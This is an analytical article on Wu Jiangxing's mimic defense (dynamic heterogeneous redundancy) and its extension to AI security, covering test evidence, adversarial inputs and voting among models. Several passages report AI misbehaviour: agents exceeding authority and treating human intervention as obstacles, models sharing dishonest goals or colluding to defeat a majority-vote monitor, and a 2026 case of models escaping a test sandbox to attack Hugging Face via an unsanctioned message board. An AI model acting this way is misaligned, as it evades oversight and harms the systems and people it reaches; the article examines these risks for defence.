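Wu concedes that DHR has no useful effect against a flaw in the application software that works whatever version it runs on, if the attack stays within that application. When every server gives the same wrong answer, the arbiter detects no disagreement. He says engineers need other methods to find and block such flaws. This exception is large because running one application on three operating systems is often easier than writing the application three times.

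Fu and colleagues also found that existing methods had no good way to compare flaws in completely different versions, and that schedulers could replace one group of versions with another that had the same weakness. They proposed measuring the similarity of two versions by how often both give wrong answers, and using past attacks to choose replacements. In their simulations, this cut the probability of a successful attack to about a twelfth of that for the best existing method. But they estimate similarity by assuming that the known inputs are a random sample of all possible inputs, and attackers don't choose their inputs at random.

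Wu also makes a more ambitious mathematical argument, comparing a computer under attack to a noisy communication line. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in the 1940s that suitable coding can make messages over such a line almost free of errors. In Wu's version, the different servers serve as the code and the arbiter as the decoder. He says that his theorems, set out in a 2020 book, allow engineers to treat attacks as random noise and apply ordinary reliability methods. However, Shannon's result assumed random noise, and an attacker can study the system and adapt. The comparison holds only if replacing versions stops the attacker from building on earlier attempts and if shared flaws are rare.

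The low failure rates that critical systems require would also be very hard to confirm. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between versions at such rates. They were writing about accidental failures, which are easier to measure than attacks.

Cost is the other long-standing objection, since three versions of a program cost around three times as much to write as one. Wu puts the extra cost of DHR at under 20%, but this is relative to high-reliability commercial products, which are already expensive. Wu also notes that the cost depends on how many functions need protection. Shape of Code observes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper, and that people have begun to experiment with producing many of them. Cheaper versions would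 help with Wu's costs, but would not help much with common-mode flaws if one model wrote them all and repeated its own mistakes.

### The 2016 test and early use

Wu's team finished two mimic defense prototypes, a router and a web server, around the start of 2016. The partners included the army's Information Engineering University, Fudan University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Information Engineering, and the equipment makers ZTE and FiberHome.

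The main official test ran from January to June that year. The science ministry commissioned it, and Shanghai's science and technology commission organised nine testing bodies to run it, including the National Research Center for Information Technology Security. The rules barred firewalls, antivirus software and encrypted authentication, and nobody could patch flaws during the test. Testers attacked the systems from outside, examined their internal workings, planted backdoors and injected malicious software with the developers' cooperation.

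Luo and colleagues report that the results of all 204 test cases, grouped into 113 items and 13 categories, matched the theory. Xinhua reports that no attack succeeded in six months, and that 21 academicians and more than 110 experts took part at different stages. In August 2016 the evaluation committee concluded that mimic defense could resist attacks through known and unknown flaws without other protection.

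The test is good evidence that the basic mechanism works. Planting backdoors let the testers check that the arbiter masked a compromised version, and the ban on other defences ruled them out as an explanation for the result. The test is weaker evidence about common-mode flaws. The testers examined coordinated attacks, but Luo and colleagues do not say in how many cases several versions had the same flaw. Even if all 204 cases had been randomly chosen attacks, the absence of any success would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%. The ministry and the Shanghai authorities had also supported the research, and Wu and Luo, who were among those who published the results, had an interest in them. Luo is presumably the same Luo Xingguo whom the Zhengzhou reporters credited, along with two other men, with the HJD-04.

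Luo and colleagues claimed less for mimic defense than the committee did, writing that it would not solve every security problem and should work alongside existing methods. Wu showed it at the World Internet Conference in November 2016 and offered to share it with the world.

He wrote that by early 2022 Chinese organisations were running demonstrations in telecommunications, industrial control and smart cars. He said the results "remarkably meet theoretical expectations" but did not give the number of systems, attacks or failures. By then, Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing had set up NEST, a round-the-clock testbed for prototypes and commercial products. Zhejiang Lab, another research institute, was building one for industrial control systems and expected to finish it in 2023.

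## Purple Mountain Laboratories and the turn to AI security

Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research institute in Nanjing, now hosts much of the work on mimic defense. You Xiaohu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is its director. Wu has worked with the laboratory since at least October 2020, when China Daily described him as head of the team that developed a new server there. *Opportunities and challenges of security and safety in AI-empowered ecological construction* (Wu, 2026), an editorial for the journal Security and Safety, lists his affiliations as NDSC, the laboratory, the Songshan Laboratory in Zhengzhou and Fudan University. The biography at the end of his 2022 paper mentions only NDSC. He has evidently led research in Nanjing, but his formal post there, if any, is uncertain.

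The laboratory looks more like a second base for Wu's Zhengzhou group than the source of its ideas. Guangming Daily's *我国在新一代通信网内生安全领域取得多项新成果* (2026) describes endogenous security, Wu's term for security that comes from how a system is built, as a technology that originated at the laboratory, but its roots are older. Wu dates his own study of the theory to 2013, and the 2016 prototypes came from his army university and its partners. NDSC staff are still prominent in the Nanjing work, and the centre's chief engineer, Ji Xinsheng, presented the latest results on 6G networks in December 2026.

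According to China Daily, nobody had breached any equipment like the 2020 server, despite numerous tests by Chinese institutions and more than 6 million attacks from around the world. But most attacks on internet-connected machines are automated attempts to use well-known flaws, and an ordinary server with up-to-date software would survive nearly all of them. A few skilled attackers with inside knowledge and plenty of time would be a harder test than millions of such attempts.

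### From networks to models

Wu's theory was broad enough to cover AI from the start. In 2022 he argued that every function people build brings unintended side effects or hidden functions. He quoted Hegel on contradiction as the root of all movement, and called the resulting weaknesses "genetic defects". Some are common to all digital systems, while others are specific to one kind of system. He expected a general remedy only for the common defects, and proposed dynamic heterogeneous redundancy (DHR), which compares differently built versions of a system and swaps them over time.

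An AI system has both kinds of defect. The chips, operating systems and software libraries under a model contain ordinary flaws, so engineers can protect them in the same way as a web server. Training adjusts a very large number of values in the model until its outputs fit the examples, so when the model goes wrong there may be no faulty line of code to patch. Under Wu's classification, the model's defects are individual, and he had written that individual problems usually have no uniform solution. Researchers who applied DHR to AI nevertheless proposed it for both kinds.

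In *Preface*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) summarise a survey that traces the problems of deep learning to three built-in limits: people cannot follow how a model reaches its output, the model cannot detect whether that output is right or fair, and it struggles with anything unlike its training data. The last limit describes the image classifiers of the time better than the models of 2026. The editors say the survey's results confirm that DHR is superior to conventional defences. Their preface is not an independent assessment, because it appeared in the journal on whose editorial board Wu serves.

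In his January 2026 editorial, Wu gave a longer list of risks, including data leaks, poisoned training, inputs designed to deceive a model, untraceable generated content, and robots that make dangerous decisions on their own. He warned that spreading AI without regard for security risked "feeding a tiger only to be devoured by it", and said the journal would prioritize research on designing endogenous security into AI products. Only some of these risks come from how models are built. Poisoning and deceptive inputs exploit the way models learn, but tracing content depends largely on keeping records. Wu reported no experiments in the editorial and did not explain how one design would address all of these risks.

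Other researchers now use similar language without Wu's architecture. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, lists hallucinations (confident false statements), biases and a lack of safety awareness among "endogenous threats". These can do harm without an attacker, which goes beyond Wu's earlier argument that most threats needed both an internal flaw and someone outside to exploit it. One of the survey's remedies, cross-checking an agent's work while it runs, is close to his.

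### How models are meant to check one another

Suppose a car uses three differently trained models to read road signs, and an attacker puts a small sticker on a stop sign, designed to make the first model read it as a speed limit. The other two still read "stop", so the arbiter, the part that compares outputs, accepts their answer, and the system can replace the first model. This works even if nobody has seen the sticker before or knows why it affected the first model.

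A pattern made to fool one model often fools others, because models trained on similar data learn similar features. The survey that Zhang and colleagues summarise accepts this, but defends DHR on the grounds that the models will usually be wrong in different ways. If one reads the sign as a speed limit, another as "yield" and the third as "no entry", the arbiter finds no agreement and the car can slow down.

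This gives more protection when there are more possible answers. In the worst case, the sticker deceives all three models. If each then picks a wrong answer at random, the probability that at least two pick the same one is about 3% with 100 possible answers, 62.5% with five, and 100% for a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. Real models also tend to confuse things that look alike, so they are more likely to agree than if they picked at random. Many security decisions are yes-or-no, such as whether to allow a payment or run a command.

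In one of the survey's image experiments, the researchers trained networks of the same type on about 10,000 pictures in five categories, but processed the pictures differently for each network, for instance to bring out edges or textures. An attack on one network could push its accuracy below 1% while others stayed above 90%. This shows that different training can stop an attack from spreading to other networks. But the attack was designed against a single network, and an attacker who knew about the others would target them all.

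The researchers tried that too, treating three models as one target. Accuracy fell, although their method of training for diversity held up better than the earlier methods they tested. This second test better shows what a determined attacker could do. It supports the modest claim that varied models are harder to deceive together, but not that an attacker who defeats one will leave the rest untouched.

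With language models, two correct answers to the same question can have no sentence in common, so the arbiter has to judge whether they mean the same thing. If another language model does the judging, its flaws become part of the system. Models from different companies may also have learned from much of the same text and so repeat the same error, a common-mode flaw that does not come from their software.

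### When the models share a wrong goal

Deceptive inputs make a model fail at its task. AI alignment concerns a different danger, that a capable model pursues something its developers did not want. Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity specialist and, like Wu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, drew this distinction in a talk on 20 November 2026. Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界* (2026) reports that he described a class of risk in which the technology has no defect. An agent whose goal outweighs its constraints treats rules and human intervention as obstacles, and exceeds its authority to get around them. Fang blamed reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, for weakening the constraints.

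Fang did not mention Wu, but his point reveals a gap in DHR. If similar rewards have trained all three models to put a high score ahead of an honest answer, all three may give the same dishonest answer, and the arbiter will pass it on because they agree. Replacing one model with another trained in the same way does not fix this. Comparing outputs can help when only one model has the wrong goal and its outputs reveal it, but a model that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave will match the others until then.

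Wu argues for majority judgement, but in 2022 he wrote that it works only if there is no "collective fraud or underground collusion" among the members of the group. This condition matters more for AI than for web servers, because AI agents, unlike web servers, may be able to collude. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) cites earlier work on collusion between models and on malicious prompts that spread from one model to the next.

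In a July 2026 case, OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to China News Service's *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The case shows that engineers can't take for granted the separation that Wu's majority rule requires, though it was not a test of DHR, because nobody had set these agents to check one another.

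Some Chinese researchers look for the answer inside the model. At a forum in Beijing that same month, Zeng Yi of Renmin University argued that scattered defences could not cover every risk. He wanted models to develop "endogenous" moral judgement from self-perception and empathy, alongside outside regulation. Wu uses the same word, but he hopes to build a trustworthy system from untrustworthy models rather than make each model trustworthy, as Zeng does. Fang would limit what any agent may do. For example, it could plan but not rewrite its final goal, and use tools but not widen its own permissions. These limits address the shared-goal problem more directly than voting does, if people can enforce them.

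### The October 2026 speech

In October 2026, Wu told TechWorld, a security conference in Beijing, that AI was overtaking human experts at finding flaws and planning attacks. East Money reports that he called his remedy the "science of construction" and urged the whole industry to make systems secure by design. The security company NSFOCUS launched its own security concept at the same event. The industry Wu was addressing profits from alarm about attacks, but he was also telling it that its usual products were inadequate.

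Good evidence supports what he said about finding flaws. According to CCTV News's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), Wang Lihong, an official at China's internet regulator, had told a press conference on 1 September that some leading models had become far better at this, which made attacks easier and upset the traditional reliance on patches. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) puts the year's total at more than 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, much the same share as before, so the number exploited also roughly doubled.

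Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that VulnCheck had reviewed the AI company Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Wu is right about speed and volume, because no team of human experts could search so much code so quickly.

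The evidence on planning attacks is weaker. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI agents can carry out a real attack without a human directing each step, but not that they do it better than the best human teams. Wu may be right about this too, but East Money's short account includes no comparison to support it.

A growing backlog of unfixed flaws strengthens the case for systems that tolerate them, but AI also creates a new problem for DHR. To defeat three servers with different operating systems, an attacker once needed expert knowledge of all three. An AI system can study them together and search for a flaw they share, or for three flaws that produce the same wrong output. Developers can use the same tools to find shared flaws first, and the advantage will go to whichever side searches more thoroughly.

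### The Nanjing conference

Purple Mountain Laboratories held its sixth conference on endogenous security in communication networks on 5 and 6 December 2026, with AI's effect on attack and defence as the main theme. You Xiaohu told the opening session that finding and patching flaws after the fact could no longer cope with unknown threats, and that networks needed mimic defense and similar Chinese technologies, according to Xinhua's *第六届新一代通信网内生安全学术大会举行* (2026). A related conference in Nanjing the year before had already included AI security and unmanned systems in its call for papers, according to myhuiban's *IEEE CRESS 2025*.

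Wu released a monograph whose title translates as "The Philosophy and Mathematical Principles of Network Endogenous Security". He also gave a talk on moving from "the art of confrontation" to "the science of construction", the phrase he had used in Beijing. The mathematics matters most, because his claim that engineers can calculate a system's security depends on it. Readers will want to know whether he justifies treating an adaptive attacker as random noise and whether his proofs allow for flaws that every version shares.

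Wu and Zu Sijie, a vice president of the Shanghai carmaker SAIC, unveiled a connected car with an endogenous security system. Guangming Daily calls it the world's first mass-produced car of this kind. Guo Hui, who leads work on intelligent driving at SAIC's electric brand IM Motors, explained how the company had used the technology. Its stated aim is to keep the car's core functions working during an unforeseen attack.

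Cars suit Wu's argument well. In 2022 he pointed out that recorded cyber incidents involving cars rose nearly eightfold between 2016 and 2020. The 2011 international safety standard he cited mainly covered electrical and electronic failures, not hacking. Chinese companies were only demonstrating his methods in smart cars in 2022, so a production model is commercial progress. How well it resists attack is still unknown. Neither Xinhua nor Guangming Daily reports a test result, or says which functions have several versions and how quickly the car can choose between them. Speed is critical because the arbiter could reach a correct decision to brake too late.

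The laboratory signed agreements with Huawei, ZTE and six other companies, including the mobile equipment maker CICT Mobile, to build up an industry around secure communication networks, from chips to applications. Huawei and ZTE had overtaken the company that sold Wu's telephone switch in the 1990s, and ZTE had already helped with the mimic defense prototypes. Their support could bring his ideas into many networks that the laboratory couldn't reach alone. But Xinhua mentions no sums of money, delivery dates or promised products, so the agreements are a statement of intent.

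Researchers also showed three new systems. One reproduces satellite networks in the laboratory, where engineers can inject combinations of faults and attacks and watch the links reconfigure within seconds. Another uses a large language model to control a swarm of drones. The third generates websites, and its developers say it can remove flaws as it writes the code and choose between outputs while the site runs. This could make it cheaper to build different versions of the same site, but those versions might share mistakes. The organisers published no failure rates for any of the systems.

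Almost the only figures from the conference were for attendance at the ninth "Qiangwang" mimic defense contest, held alongside it. Nearly 600 teams entered the online preliminaries, 124 of them international, and the foreign competitors came from 31 countries. The teams attacked real hardware and software using large language models and autonomous agents. The finals had six tracks, including connected cars, AI systems and a small base station for early 6G technology.

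The organisers added a test for common-mode flaws, the most important weakness in Wu's design. The results would be most useful if they showed how many teams made several versions fail together, how long it took them and how much they knew about the system beforehand. Xinhua's report gives the number of teams but not the number of successful attacks.
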